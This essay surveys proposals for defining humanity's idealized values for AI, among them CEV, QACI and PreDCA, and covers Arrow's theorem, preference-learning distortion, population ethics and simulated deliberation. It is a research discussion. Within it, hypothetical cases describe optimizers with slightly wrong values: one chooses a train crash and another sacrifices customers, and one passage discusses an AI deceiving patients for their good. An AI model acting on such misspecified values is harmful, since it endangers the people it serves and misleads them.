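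The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, except in the simplest cases, no voting rule can meet all five conditions listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*. The rule must accept any coherent individual preferences, and it must follow preferences that everyone shares. It must not let one person's strict preferences always prevail. Its comparison of two options must depend only on how individuals compare those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives). The result must be an ordering, without cycles.

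Arrow's framework uses only the order of each person's preferences. lukeprog (2011), in *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, suggested that CEV might escape because brains seem to encode how strongly people prefer things. Strengths can certainly break the cycle:

| | Garden | Stars | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fred | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| His sister | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
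| Steve | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

The stars win, but if Steve's feelings are twice as strong as this scale assumes, the totals become 2.0, 1.9 and 2.2, and the simulation wins. Steve's choices between lotteries do not show whether to double his numbers, because doubling his utility function would not change which lotteries he prefers.

Giving everyone a scale from 0 to 1 treats people alike but violates independence. *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013) pointed out that Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler had extended Arrow's result to preferences with strengths. A commenter traced the failure to rescaling, which the three futures illustrate. If the simulation proves impossible, Fred and Steve each rescale to give the garden 1 and the stars 0, while Fred's sister does the reverse. The garden now beats the stars by 2 to 1, although nobody has changed their mind about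 either. A fixed scale shared by everyone would prevent this, but somebody would have to justify the scale, and a person with very strong preferences could outweigh everyone else.

The same commenter thought a theorem by Harsanyi more relevant than Arrow's. If the group and each of its members satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is, then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' functions. The theorem greatly narrows the choice of rule but does not determine the weights.

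One tradition tries to compare people through extended preferences, which are preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in a different situation. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, show that a problem related to Arrow's also arises when these preferences are aggregated. They consider three responses and recommend rules that violate independence. This seems reasonable for idealized values, because independence is most appealing when outsiders can manipulate an election by adding or removing candidates. An AI choosing among possible futures could at least fix the list of futures and the scale before comparing them.

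### Whether coherence avoids the problem

Yudkowsky proposed that an AI act only where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, which he calls coherence, rather than rank every possible future by a vote. CEV therefore drops Arrow's requirement of a complete ordering. If coherence meant unanimity, CEV could satisfy all of Arrow's other conditions, but it would not rank the garden, the stars and the simulation.

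But Yudkowsky's rule is looser than unanimity, and requiring a large majority is not enough to prevent cycles. With ten futures and ten equally large groups, the rankings can be arranged so that 90% of people support every step of a cycle. As with the three futures, each group starts at a different point in the circle. Yudkowsky's rule also weighs the strength of wishes, which requires comparing strengths across people. CEV thus avoids Arrow's theorem only where it gives no answer, and elsewhere it is subject to the trade-offs that the theorem describes. An AI that takes no side where CEV gives no answer will still leave the world in some state that many people oppose.

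CEV might also avoid Arrow's impossibility result if growing up together made people's rankings similar enough, because the theorem applies to rules that must work for every set of rankings. For example, majority preferences would not cycle if the futures could be arranged in a line from cautious to bold and everyone liked each future less the further it was from their favorite. Whether reflection has this effect is an empirical question.

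Arrow's theorem easily meets the first condition, since it shows that no rule based on rankings can be ideally fair. It meets the second less well, because any of several assumptions could be dropped and the theorem gives no reason to drop one rather than another. It has had only a modest influence on the proposals. Ku proposed ranking lotteries instead of outcomes for a different reason, and the parliament and the vote that PreDCA might use still need detailed rules.

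### How much information comparisons lose

A related problem arises with language models, which companies commonly train by showing people two answers and asking which is better. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) asked whether such comparisons lead to high average utility when users want different things. They measure this with distortion, defined as the best achievable average utility divided by the average that a method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the average utility that was possible.

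In their model, a user whose utilities for answers x and y are u(x) and u(y), both between 0 and 1, prefers x with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

where a larger β makes choices follow utilities more reliably. Suppose that β is 5, that 30% of users value x at 1 and y at 0, and that the rest value x at 0 and y at 0.2. The average utility of x is 0.30 and that of y is only 0.14, but y wins about 51% of comparisons. The minority's strong preference adds too little to x's chance of winning, because a probability cannot rise above 1.

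Gölz and colleagues proved that if each user makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

in some cases, however many users take part. For β = 5 this is about 2.5. A method called Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average, achieves this bound. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits one imaginary user to everybody's comparisons. Its distortion is at least about β for large β, and it can grow exponentially with β when the trained model has to stay close to the original one.

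The theorem also shows that the missing information is how much more each user likes one answer than another, which many repeated comparisons from the same user would reveal. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, instead use what a service already knows about its users to give different groups different answers. If half the users value only coffee and half only tea, any single policy gives an average of one half, while serving each group its favorite gives 1. Their method achieves the bound for every group at once, even when groups overlap, and does better for groups whose members largely agree. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. When the information about users is unrelated to their preferences, the original bound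 returns.

These results meet all three conditions for the problem of training language models, but they concern people's present preferences. The response works because Fred and his sister can drink different things, so it would not help them choose between leaving the Earth as a garden and dismantling it for starships.

### Futures with different people in them

Even a single perfectly informed judge would have trouble ranking futures that contain different numbers of people. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, thought that Arrow's theorem might not bind AI systems, which may be able to compare people's preferences, but that theorems from population ethics would. In one of them, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius showed that four attractive principles conflict. Suppose that welfare levels up to 3 describe lives barely worth living, and consider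 four populations:

- A: a million people at 100
- A+: the same million at 101, and a billion others at 1
- B: the same number of people as in A+, all at 2
- B′: the same number again, all at 3

Making everyone in A better off and adding lives worth living should not make things worse, so A+ is at least as good as A. If a billion is large enough, a principle of aversion to inequality makes B at least as good as A+. B′ is better than B because everyone in B′ is better off. But a principle of quality holds that some population with excellent lives, which we can suppose is A, is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living. Then A is at least as good as B′, which makes the ranking circular.

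Any complete ranking of these futures must break one of the principles. Learning the ranking from people doesn't avoid this, because the theorem applies however someone arrives at the ranking. Eckersley thinks a parliament of moral theories doesn't avoid it either. A fixed exchange rate between total and average welfare also fails to avoid it. A rate that seems sensible for eight billion people will make the average almost irrelevant for eight trillion, because the total is then a thousand times larger at the same average.

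Eckersley responds by making the AI's goal uncertain. One version lets the AI leave some comparisons undecided. At least two comparisons in the circle must then be undecided, because if only one were, the others would decide it. Another version gives a probability that one future is better than another. Any complete ranking breaks at least one of the n principles in the circle, so the probabilities of breaking them add up to at least 1, and the largest is at least 1/n. For the four populations, an AI must give at least one principle at least a 25% chance of being wrong.

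Leaving an AI's goal undecided makes the theorem less of a problem but does not remove it. The AI still has to act, and Eckersley admits that none of the obvious policies, such as waiting, asking people or choosing at random, is ideal. If the AI instead assigns a utility to each future under every candidate ranking and maximizes the average, it has a complete ranking again, and that ranking violates one of the theorem's principles. Eckersley conjectured that uncertain goals would also make powerful AI systems less likely to disempower others, but did not prove it.

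The result shows that no definition can agree with all our firm intuitions about populations, so adequacy can't require this. Eckersley proposes giving up the complete ranking, although someone else could reasonably give up a principle instead. CEV had already dropped the complete ranking in 2004 for a different reason. Of the later proposals, Armstrong's, Ku's and PreDCA still aim for a utility function.

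### Almost the right values

Since every proposal will probably contain errors, it matters how much harm a small error can do. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) models a set of possible worlds, a human value function f and an AI's value function g, both with values from 0 to 1. Researchers deploy the AI only if g passes a test of similarity to f. The AI then shifts probability towards worlds that g rates highly, and does so more strongly as its power grows. The paper calls g catastrophic if this eventually drives the expected value of f to its minimum, whatever the starting probabilities and the method of optimization.

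Their simplest test limits the share of worlds on which f and g disagree. If f rates no world as perfect, a catastrophic g can pass the test whenever it allows even one disagreement. The proof gives the worst world a rating of 1 and copies f everywhere else. In their example, an AI controls two railroad switches, and only one of the four settings causes a crash:

| Setting | Human value | AI's value |
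|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

Suppose all four settings start equally likely, and the AI multiplies the probability of each by e^(k·g), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The expected human value is 0.50 at k = 0 and 0.49 at k = 1, but it falls to 0.26 at k = 10 and below 0.01 at k = 50. Someone who tested only small values of k would see little of this decline.

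A second, milder theorem applies when people rate some worlds as perfect and f takes at least three different values. A catastrophic g must then disagree with f about every perfect world and at least one other. If 200 of 1,000 worlds are perfect, g must be wrong about at least 201. The strict definition of "catastrophic" makes this less reassuring than it looks. An AI that rated all 200 perfect worlds correctly but also gave the worst world a 1 would not count as catastrophic, even though the worst world would tie for the top rating and some methods of optimization would still pick it.

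When worlds vary continuously, a catastrophic g always exists, however strict the limit on how often g may differ noticeably from f. For example, g can match f except for a spike at the worst world that is narrow enough to stay within the limit. In another version, the AI knows every attribute that people care about and is wrong only about the trade-offs between them. A restaurant AI that values both meals served and customer satisfaction might then serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

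CEV is supposed to find out what is good for people with reasonable accuracy. Although the proof for the railroad case is very short and the worry behind it is old, the theorem shows that being right about 99% of possible worlds is not accurate enough for an AI that searches for the world it rates highest. Researchers instead need a guarantee that limits the size of the worst error, as the 2ε bound does, rather than how often errors occur.

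Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that catastrophic value functions exist, not that training is likely to produce one. Maier, Maier and David (2025) go further in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, arguing that flaws in specification and training are inevitable and that nobody can tell in advance when more optimization will become harmful, so developers need a firm limit on optimization. The case for inevitable flaws is strong, but the claim that severe failure is the likely default is weaker because it depends on which errors training tends to produce, which the existence theorems do not show.

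The other assumption to change is that the AI picks the highest-rated option. Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers, an idea from 2016, which choose at random from the top-rated fraction of options. If a spike covers one world in a million and the AI picks with equal probability from the top 1%, it lands on the spike one time in 10,000. It will also usually miss the best worlds. The theorems date from 2026, so it is too early to say whether they will influence new definitions of idealized values.

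## Approximations that can be run

Nobody can run any of the six proposals, but people often work with quantities they can't calculate exactly. Archimedes proved that π lies between 3 10/71 and 3 1/7 by working out the perimeters of two 96-sided polygons, one inside a circle and one around it. He could therefore know that each figure was wrong by at most about 0.002 without having the correct value to compare it with. A similar bound for idealized values would make the lack of a correct answer to check against much less of a problem.

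An approximation, in the strict sense, has four parts: an ideal target, a procedure that people can run, a measure of the distance between the procedure's output and the target, and a bound on that distance or an estimate of it. A system with only the first two is a substitute. Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster, and acts on the reply. This system has a target, CEV, and a procedure that takes seconds, but no way to measure the distance between them. The reply may be excellent, but nobody can tell how far it is from CEV or whether next year's chatbot will come closer.

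### Solomonoff induction

The best-known attempt to approximate an uncomputable ideal comes from the theory of prediction. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed that a predictor should take a weighted vote of every program that could have produced the data so far, with each extra bit of length halving a program's weight. No computer can calculate this vote exactly, because some programs run forever without producing anything and no general method can identify them all.

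A computer can still run many programs for a limited time and keep track of the unfinished ones. Suppose that programs with a total weight of 0.06 fit the data and predict that the next bit will be 1. Programs with a weight of 0.02 fit the data and predict 0, and another 0.02 are still running. The probability of a 1 would be 80% (0.08/0.10) if all the unfinished programs turned out to predict 1, and 60% (0.06/0.10) if they all predicted 0, so the ideal answer must lie between these figures. More computing may narrow the range but isn't guaranteed to close it. With a long record of data, the range is nearly useless because the unfinished programs far outweigh the few that fit.

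A different guarantee is more practical. A predictor scored in bits loses one bit when it gives the actual outcome a probability of 1/2, two bits for 1/4, and so on. A predictor that starts with 1,024 equally weighted programs will lose at most 10 bits more than the best of them (log₂ 1,024 = 10), however long the data. Solomonoff's ideal has the same kind of guarantee relative to every computable predictor, so the approximation clearly gives up any guarantee about programs that are not on its list. Researchers can also score predictors as each new bit arrives, but they never get such data about what Fred would value after ideal reflection.

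### Computing a reflective equilibrium

Reflective equilibrium, one of the ideas behind CEV, is easier to turn into a program than most accounts of good reflection. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) describes a process in which people start with their initial views on a topic and look for a few principles that systematize them. When the views and principles conflict, people adjust both until they fit. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) presents a formal model of this process.

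Their model contains a finite list of sentences with fixed logical connections. A person's state consists of a set C of accepted sentences and a set T of principles, and its score is

Z = α_A · A(C, T) + α_S · S(T) + α_F · F(C, C₀)

The account term, A, measures how well the consequences of the principles match the accepted sentences. Systematicity, S, rewards having few principles with many consequences, and faithfulness, F, rewards keeping the initial views C₀. The three weights add up to 1. The program picks the principles that score highest given the current views, then the views that score highest given those principles, and repeats both steps until neither changes anything.

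In one example, a person starts with four views. A principle that the person has not yet adopted implies three of them, and the fourth contradicts one of those three. The program adopts the principle and its other consequences and drops the fourth view. In another example, two incompatible principles systematize the initial views equally well, so the program chooses between them at random and the person can end up with either.

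Beisbart and colleagues proved that every run stops, because the score never falls and the number of possible states is finite. A run can stop before reaching the global optimum, the state with the highest possible score, because the program never revises views and principles at the same time. With 500 random sets of initial views on one network of seven sentences and their negations, 95% of the end points were global optima. Of these, 75% were also full equilibria, in which the principles imply every accepted view and nothing else. When the researchers varied the weights instead, the figures were 88% and 65%.

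Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested the model much more widely, with 200 random networks and 36 combinations of weights. They also tried linear penalties in place of the original squared ones, and a program that can change the attitude to only one sentence at a time. This gave 576,000 setups.

| Version | End points that are global optima | Global optima that some run reaches | End points that are full equilibria |
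|---|---|---|---|
| Squared penalties, full search (original) | 76% | 49% | 9% |
| Linear penalties, full search | 73% | 33% | 23% |
| Squared penalties, one change at a time | 33% | 27% | 5% |
| Linear penalties, one change at a time | 45% | 14% | 20% |

The original version's share of optimal end points ranged from 31% to 98% depending on the weights. It was between about half and two-thirds with weights close to those of the 2021 example, so the earlier 95% was probably due in large part to testing one small, tidy network. Longer lists are also harder to search. A list of n sentences and their negations allows 3ⁿ sets of views that don't contain both a sentence and its negation, which is 19,683 sets for nine sentences but about 850 billion for 25. A full search soon becomes impossible, and the versions that make one change at a time find optimal end points less often as the list grows.

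This model has all four parts of an approximation, because for short lists a computer can check every state and measure how far a run fell short of the target. But the target, the state with the highest Z, is only a substitute for what a person would conclude on reflection, and nobody has measured how far apart the two are.

In the linear version of the model, the result depends on the weights given to account and faithfulness. If account has more weight, the principles in every global optimum match the accepted views exactly. If faithfulness has slightly more weight, the best state keeps every initial view, even when those views contradict one another. A small change in the weights therefore determines whether Fred revises his views to fit a theory or keeps them all, and reflective equilibrium as philosophers describe it does not fix the weights. The model's Fred also cannot think of a new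 sentence or learn a new fact. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) makes the general point that optimizing a specified objective does not fully amount to reflective equilibrium, which involves substantive revision of principles and judgments.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes algorithms that make a language model's outputs more coherent, and links coherence to greater accuracy and truthfulness. This is some evidence that coherence helps with questions that have known answers, but leaves open whether coherence helps with questions of value. Groups add a further difficulty. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023), Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran a simulation that guaranteed every individual would reach an equilibrium, and still found it surprisingly hard to get a community to converge on a few equilibria.

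### Asking real people

Other procedures use real people instead of a model of them. In a deliberative poll, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, organizers survey a representative sample, provide information and time for discussion, and then survey the same people again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the aim as finding out what such a sample would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue more deeply. This resembles CEV but is less ambitious, and part of its error can be bounded. If 57% of 500 randomly chosen participants end up supporting a plan, support would probably have been within about four percentage points of that figure if the whole public had taken part. The bound covers error from the choice of participants, but not how their views might have changed with another month of discussion.

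Extrapolating the trend is also unsafe. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyzed three large deliberative polls and found that participants changed places relative to one another instead of simply moving together. Disagreement increased on some questions, including 9% of those in one poll.

Two systems from 2024 used language models to help people reflect. In one, the moral graph by Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, a chatbot interviewed people about what they would pay attention to in a difficult situation and summarized each answer as a value. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another would have become wiser, and their judgments became arrows in a graph. The graph is meant to approximate something like the values people would hold if they were wiser. The arrows record what people now think wisdom is, so they can't be used to measure how far the graph is from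 those values. Researchers could crudely estimate this distance by following the participants for some years to see whether their values changed in the direction of the arrows.

The Habermas Machine, by Tessler and colleagues, drafts statements that a group with opposing views might accept, predicts how each member would rank them, and revises the top-ranked statement after the members criticize it. Researchers can measure how much the members like the revised statement and compare that statement with a human mediator's. But the members' present approval may differ from what they would conclude if they knew more.

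Later work has moved toward using and testing these methods. In 2026, Laukkonen and colleagues listed collaborative value collection among the technical directions for alignment. *DeliberationBench* uses deliberative polls as a standard for judging how chatbots influence their users' views. Others have proposed replacing the participants with language models, so that a deliberation could continue for simulated years at little expense.

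### Simulated deliberation against the real thing

Two studies from September 2026 simulated deliberations that people had already held, so they could measure the simulations' error directly. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) used America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 registered voters discussed five policy areas. They gave language models personas based on 13 attributes of each participant, such as age, party and income. The personas answered the same questions before and after reading the event's briefing materials.

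Five questions were about supporters of the opposing party. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average changes in hostility were:

| | Change | Distance from the real change |
|---|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 | – |
| Assuming that nobody changes | 0 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | 1.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | 1.21 |

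Assuming that nobody changes their mind would have been more accurate than any of the five models. Part of the error may come from the setup, since the real participants also talked in moderated groups and heard competing experts, while the personas only read. But the personas also changed their answers after reading material that gave them no reason to. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as pasta, gardening and chess, hostility fell by 0.75 points for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, more than three times the effect of the real event. Compared with these articles, the policy briefings made GPT-5.1's personas more hostile and Gemini's less hostile. Adding discussion among the personas reduced GPT-5.1's error but increased Gemini's overshoot from 6.5 to 18 times the real change.

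Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, included discussion from the start and tested six models, several of them newer, with their reasoning switched off. They simulated a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. For each model, they created 498 agents from real respondents' records, gave them summaries of both sides to read, and then had them debate in groups of six.

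Among panel members who took a side, support for resuming construction was 57.0% before they received any information, 59.3% after they had studied the issue and 59.2% after three days of deliberation. The agents' initial support ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model. After the debates it ranged from 31% to 49%, so all six models ended with a majority against resuming construction, the side that lost in the panel. The closest model was 10 percentage points from the panel's final figure, while the panel's initial figure was about 2 points from it.

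The choice of which distance to measure also matters. One model's support fell from 89.0% to 61.4% when its agents read the summaries, ending within about 2 points of the panel's support at that stage. The panel's support had risen, so the model ended close to the panel even though its support had moved in the opposite direction.

In other experiments, Jang and colleagues had agents debate Korean policy questions. On six of seven questions, groups that began unanimously on one side ended close to groups that began unanimously on the other. This is weaker evidence than it appears that reflection leads everyone to the same place, because the groups ended up in nearly the same positions when each agent saw only its own earlier contributions. The agents had little need of one another's arguments to converge. On five of the seven questions, real public opinion lay outside the range of the groups'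 final positions.

Neither study rules out that simulated deliberation could work. Stronger models that reason before answering might do much better, and the same tests would show whether they do. For a modest target like a three-day meeting, researchers can measure how wrong their procedure is, which nobody can yet do for CEV.

### From three days to ideal reflection

Suppose that a future model predicts real deliberations accurately, and researchers let it run for the equivalent of a thousand years. Whether the result would still be an approximation depends on how errors accumulate. Let ε be the largest error that the model makes in one round of reflection, and suppose that real reflection multiplies any difference between two starting points by at most k in each round. After many rounds, the total error is at most

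ε · (1 + k + k² + …)

Suppose ε is 0.01 for Fred's weight for liberty, which lies between 0 and 1. If each round halves differences, k is 0.5 and the total error never exceeds 0.02. If each round enlarges differences by 10%, k is 1.1 and the bound passes 1 after 26 rounds, at which point it no longer rules out any value for Fred's weight.

Researchers can estimate ε by comparing simulated deliberation with real deliberation, at least for circumstances like those of the test. These comparisons can't show that ε stays as small once the simulated people have changed far beyond anyone now living. Estimating k would require a proof or evidence about how differences between people develop over long periods of reflection. Researchers could start gathering that evidence by having the same people deliberate repeatedly, but nobody seems to have done so for any of the six proposals.

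### Checking only a part

Another response is to check only the parts of the target that are within reach. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that developers should train AI to be competent, subject to constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They call this a floor, and would let AI systems adapt to different people's values above it. They object that CEV defines correctness entirely by what humanity would want, so applying it requires solving the whole extrapolation problem. But "if we knew more, thought faster" already presupposes accuracy and competence, which researchers can check against the world today. For example, about 80% of the events to which an accurate AI gives a probability of 80% should happen.

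Checking accuracy is enough in the example of Fred's two boxes, because once Fred knows which box holds the diamond, there is nothing left to extrapolate. Where people would still disagree after learning all the facts, checking accuracy does not limit the error in the estimated values. Two AI systems could forecast equally well even if one had the goal of keeping the Earth as a garden and the other had the goal of dismantling it for starships. An accuracy score would bound part of the distance from idealized values only if someone also showed that small factual errors cause small errors in the values a person ends up with.

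The checkable part therefore works as a filter, not as an approximation. An advisor who thinks the glass of bleach holds water can't be what Fred would be if he knew more, so a failed check can rule out a candidate. But passing doesn't show that the candidate is close to what Fred would be.

Honesty and lawfulness may not even work as filters for CEV. Kazeev and Phan accept that idealized people might endorse some well-meant deception, such as exaggerating how well a treatment is likely to work so that patients stick to it. An AI following CEV would then deceive patients, while an AI that met Kazeev and Phan's standard would not. They intend this difference, but it means an AI could move further from CEV by meeting their standard more fully.

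Competence is difficult to check for a different reason. Kazeev and Phan would judge advice by its results, using measures that the evaluators fix in advance. They acknowledge that someone must first decide which results count, since educational advice could aim at higher earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion. They leave that decision to the user or treat it as a legitimate disagreement about values. Someone must therefore make the kind of choice that CEV was supposed to make before the check can begin.

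## Agreement among researchers

When nobody can run a definition or bound its error, people often ask instead whether the experts agree. This is easier to find out and requires no knowledge of the right values. But researchers can agree in at least four ways, and these are not equally good evidence:

1. Researchers working independently devise definitions that prove equivalent.
2. People agree on test cases, such as that Fred should not drink the bleach.
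3. People agree on the answer, for example that a powerful AI should pursue CEV.
4. People agree only on which work is good, and not on any definition or goal.

### Computable functions

The best example of independent agreement comes from the 1930s, when mathematicians tried to define precisely which functions a person could calculate by following fixed rules, given enough time and paper. Alonzo Church proposed a definition based on the lambda calculus, a notation for building complicated functions out of simple ones. Kurt Gödel, developing a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand, used systems of equations. Alan Turing, who did not know of Church's work, started from what a clerk does with pencil and paper and described a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time. The definitions look very different, but mathematicians soon proved that they cover exactly the same functions.

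The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that these are the functions people originally had in mind. Nobody can prove it, but nearly everyone accepts it. The agreement between definitions supports it because there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose that two researchers, working independently, each have a 20% chance of finding the right definition, and otherwise settle on one of 40 wrong ones, all equally likely. Both will find the right one 4% of the time, and both will settle on the same wrong one 1.6% of the time. If their definitions are equivalent, the chance that they are right is 4/5.6, or about 71%.

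This calculation assumes that the researchers worked independently. If the second copied the first, they were certain to agree, and the chance that they are right is still 20%. Shared training can weaken the evidence from agreement nearly as much as copying. Suppose both had the same teacher, who made one of the wrong definitions so attractive that each has a 40% chance of choosing it. They will then agree on that mistake 16% of the time, and if they agree, the chance that they are right is again about 20%.

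Gödel remained unconvinced by Church's proposal even though it was equivalent to his own definition, and changed his mind only when he saw Turing's analysis of what people do when they calculate. Similarly, a proof that two definitions of idealized values are equivalent would be impressive, but someone would still have to explain why either one captures good reflection.

### Disagreement in philosophy

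Moral philosophers have worked on idealized values for much longer than AI researchers. But David Chalmers's 2015 paper "Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?" argues that philosophers in general have not converged much on the truth about the big questions. His main evidence was a 2009 survey that he and David Bourget ran through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, in which 931 philosophers answered 30 questions. Only one view, that the external world exists and that we can know about it, had more than 80% support. Three more had over 70%.

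Bourget and Chalmers ran a larger survey in 2020, with about 1,800 respondents. On the question closest to this subject, whether there are moral facts, 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. On what makes actions right, 37% favored virtue ethics, 32% deontology and 31% consequentialism, and some chose more than one. Respondents agreed more about cases. For example, 63% would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and 13% would not. People can evidently agree on test cases while disagreeing deeply about the theory that explains them.

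The 2009 survey also shows why agreement among specialists can mislead. About 15% of all respondents accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 72% of specialists in the philosophy of religion. The specialists may know better, but it is at least as likely that believers are more inclined to enter the field. The same may be true of people who try to write down an idealization procedure, since few would spend years on it unless they already thought it was the right goal. Their agreement that it is the right goal is therefore little additional evidence that it is.

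Chalmers thinks philosophy makes some progress, but that its arguments usually lead to more sophisticated disagreement, because an opponent can nearly always reject a premise without giving up too much. Philosophers agree about many negative and conditional claims. For example, almost all of them accept Edmund Gettier's point that a justified true belief need not be knowledge, since someone who trusts a stopped clock may happen to be right about the time without knowing it. They still have no agreed definition of knowledge. Similarly, researchers can accept Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that goals cannot be inferred from behavior alone while disagreeing about which assumptions to add in order to infer them.

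The philosopher Daniel Stoljar is more optimistic. He argues that philosophers solve problems and then give the old name to a harder successor, so the subject looks stuck when it isn't. This may be partly true here. Idealized values were undefined in 2004 and still are in 2026, but researchers now ask how to locate a computer file in a universe described only by its physics, which nobody was asking in 2004. So a lack of agreement on the final answer is weak evidence that a field has made no progress, though anyone who claims progress needs some other evidence for it.

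### Whether the definitions converge

Among the six proposals, Christiano's formalization and QACI come closest to independent agreement. They appeared eleven years apart, and both have a person write the answer. If two people had reached this design separately, that would be some evidence for it.

The evidence on whether Leake and Christiano reached their designs independently is mixed. Leake first described QACI as inspired by Kosoy's PreDCA, and Leake's list of ideas for formal goals includes Ku's and Kosoy's proposals but not Christiano's. This suggests that Leake came to the design by a different route. But Christiano was formalizing an idea of Bostrom's, and Leake's explanations of QACI start from the writings of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. An index of the QACI posts, *the qaci alignment plan table of contents*, also has a heading for QACI as an implementation of CEV. Because the two designs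 share sources, their resemblance is much weaker evidence of progress than the resemblance between Turing's and Church's definitions of computability.

The two definitions are also not equivalent. In Christiano's construction, Fred might think for a thousand simulated years and remember all of them. In QACI, a long chain of Freds might each think for a day and leave a file for the next. The researchers agree on whom to ask, but there is no reason to expect the two procedures to produce the same utility function.

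Readers have found it hard to agree even on what QACI is. Leake told one reader who had tried to summarize it in a few steps that much of the summary was wrong. The two then disagreed about how to handle uncertainty over which world the AI is in. Leake's version averages the utility functions from all the hypotheses. The reader pointed out that if 5% of the probability lies on hypotheses in which something hostile supplies the answer, averaging gives the hostile answers some influence over whatever the AI does. Picking one hypothesis at random would give a 95% chance of avoiding that influence and a 5% chance of giving the hostile answers full control. The reader wasn't sure which method was safer.

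### Different starting points

One researcher has distinguished "white-box" and "black-box" approaches to understanding deliberation. In a white-box approach, theorists define ideal reasoning itself and explain why the definition is correct. In a black-box approach, they define it as whatever a group of people would conclude in a safe and supportive setting. Ku's proposal is white-box, since it starts from a theory of what moral judgments mean and of the standards people appeal to when they reflect. Christiano's proposal and QACI are black-box. Kosoy's PreDCA is neither, because it starts from the question of what makes a program an agent with a goal and has no account of reflection.

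These differences matter in test cases only a little harder than the glass-of-bleach case, such as one where Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred. Ku's definition should discard the plan because it fails Fred's own standards, while PreDCA might preserve the hatred. Under Christiano's formalization and QACI, the result depends on what the chosen person thinks about people like Fred.

The most direct comparison of the two approaches came from a reader who asked Ku how MetaEthical.AI improved on Christiano's formalization. The reader preferred Christiano's because it takes fewer sides in disputes about the nature of morality, and doubted some of Ku's assumptions. The reader also suspected that people's moral views depend less on any fundamental standards than on their surroundings, including their competition for status, and asked what Ku's algorithm would do with anyone who wanted to keep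 their views fixed against all further reflection.

Ku replied that this was not a problem, because the definition follows only correct reasoning from a person's standards and leaves out the distortions. Ku thought the distortions were more dangerous for Christiano's proposal, which simulates the whole person, biases included. The simulated people might grow wiser, but they might also keep their moral blind spots, slowly go insane, or end up with different values. Ku was unwilling to trust any human's morality with so much at stake.

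Ku and Christiano each worry about a real weakness. If Ku's theory of correct reasoning is wrong, it will be wrong for everyone at once, with no simulated person to object. Ku accepted that such a definition could be brittle and suggested having the AI check whether its theory matches our concept of "ought". If the person in Christiano's construction goes wrong, the mistake may also affect everyone, and nobody has a theory that would detect it. Neither side has a test case that the other would accept as decisive.

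Another advocate of formal specifications has chosen not to aim for CEV because they see the ways people evaluate outcomes as inconsistent and full of bugs. This researcher would look for a formal property that conservatively rules out some of the worst outcomes and guarantees a minimum of good ones, such as everyone having the resources to live at least as well as before. The approach is modeled on law, which has reduced harm by defining more and more precisely what counts as definitely bad. Ku also starts from the unreliability of human judgment, but concludes that someone must define good reasoning precisely and extrapolate from it. So researchers who agree that human judgment is unreliable and that formal definitions are needed can still disagree about what to define.

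Much of the agreement about which work is good is secondhand. One reader called Ku's proposal the most sophisticated sketch of a human-friendly AI they had seen and thought it might conceivably be sufficient. A second replied that this opinion counted for a lot and that they would seriously consider donating. Relying on someone else's opinion is a sensible way to decide where to look, but both endorsements rest on the first reader's judgment. People can also judge a criticism without knowing its details. Christiano thought the unpublished objection to his approach was serious, while another participant, who didn't know what it was, thought it was very probably either harmless or something they had thought of years before.

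### An outside review of related work

The best-documented outside review of research close to this field dates from 2016, when Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, was considering a large grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky works. Open Philanthropy found MIRI's research unusually hard to judge and asked MIRI for five of its best recent results.

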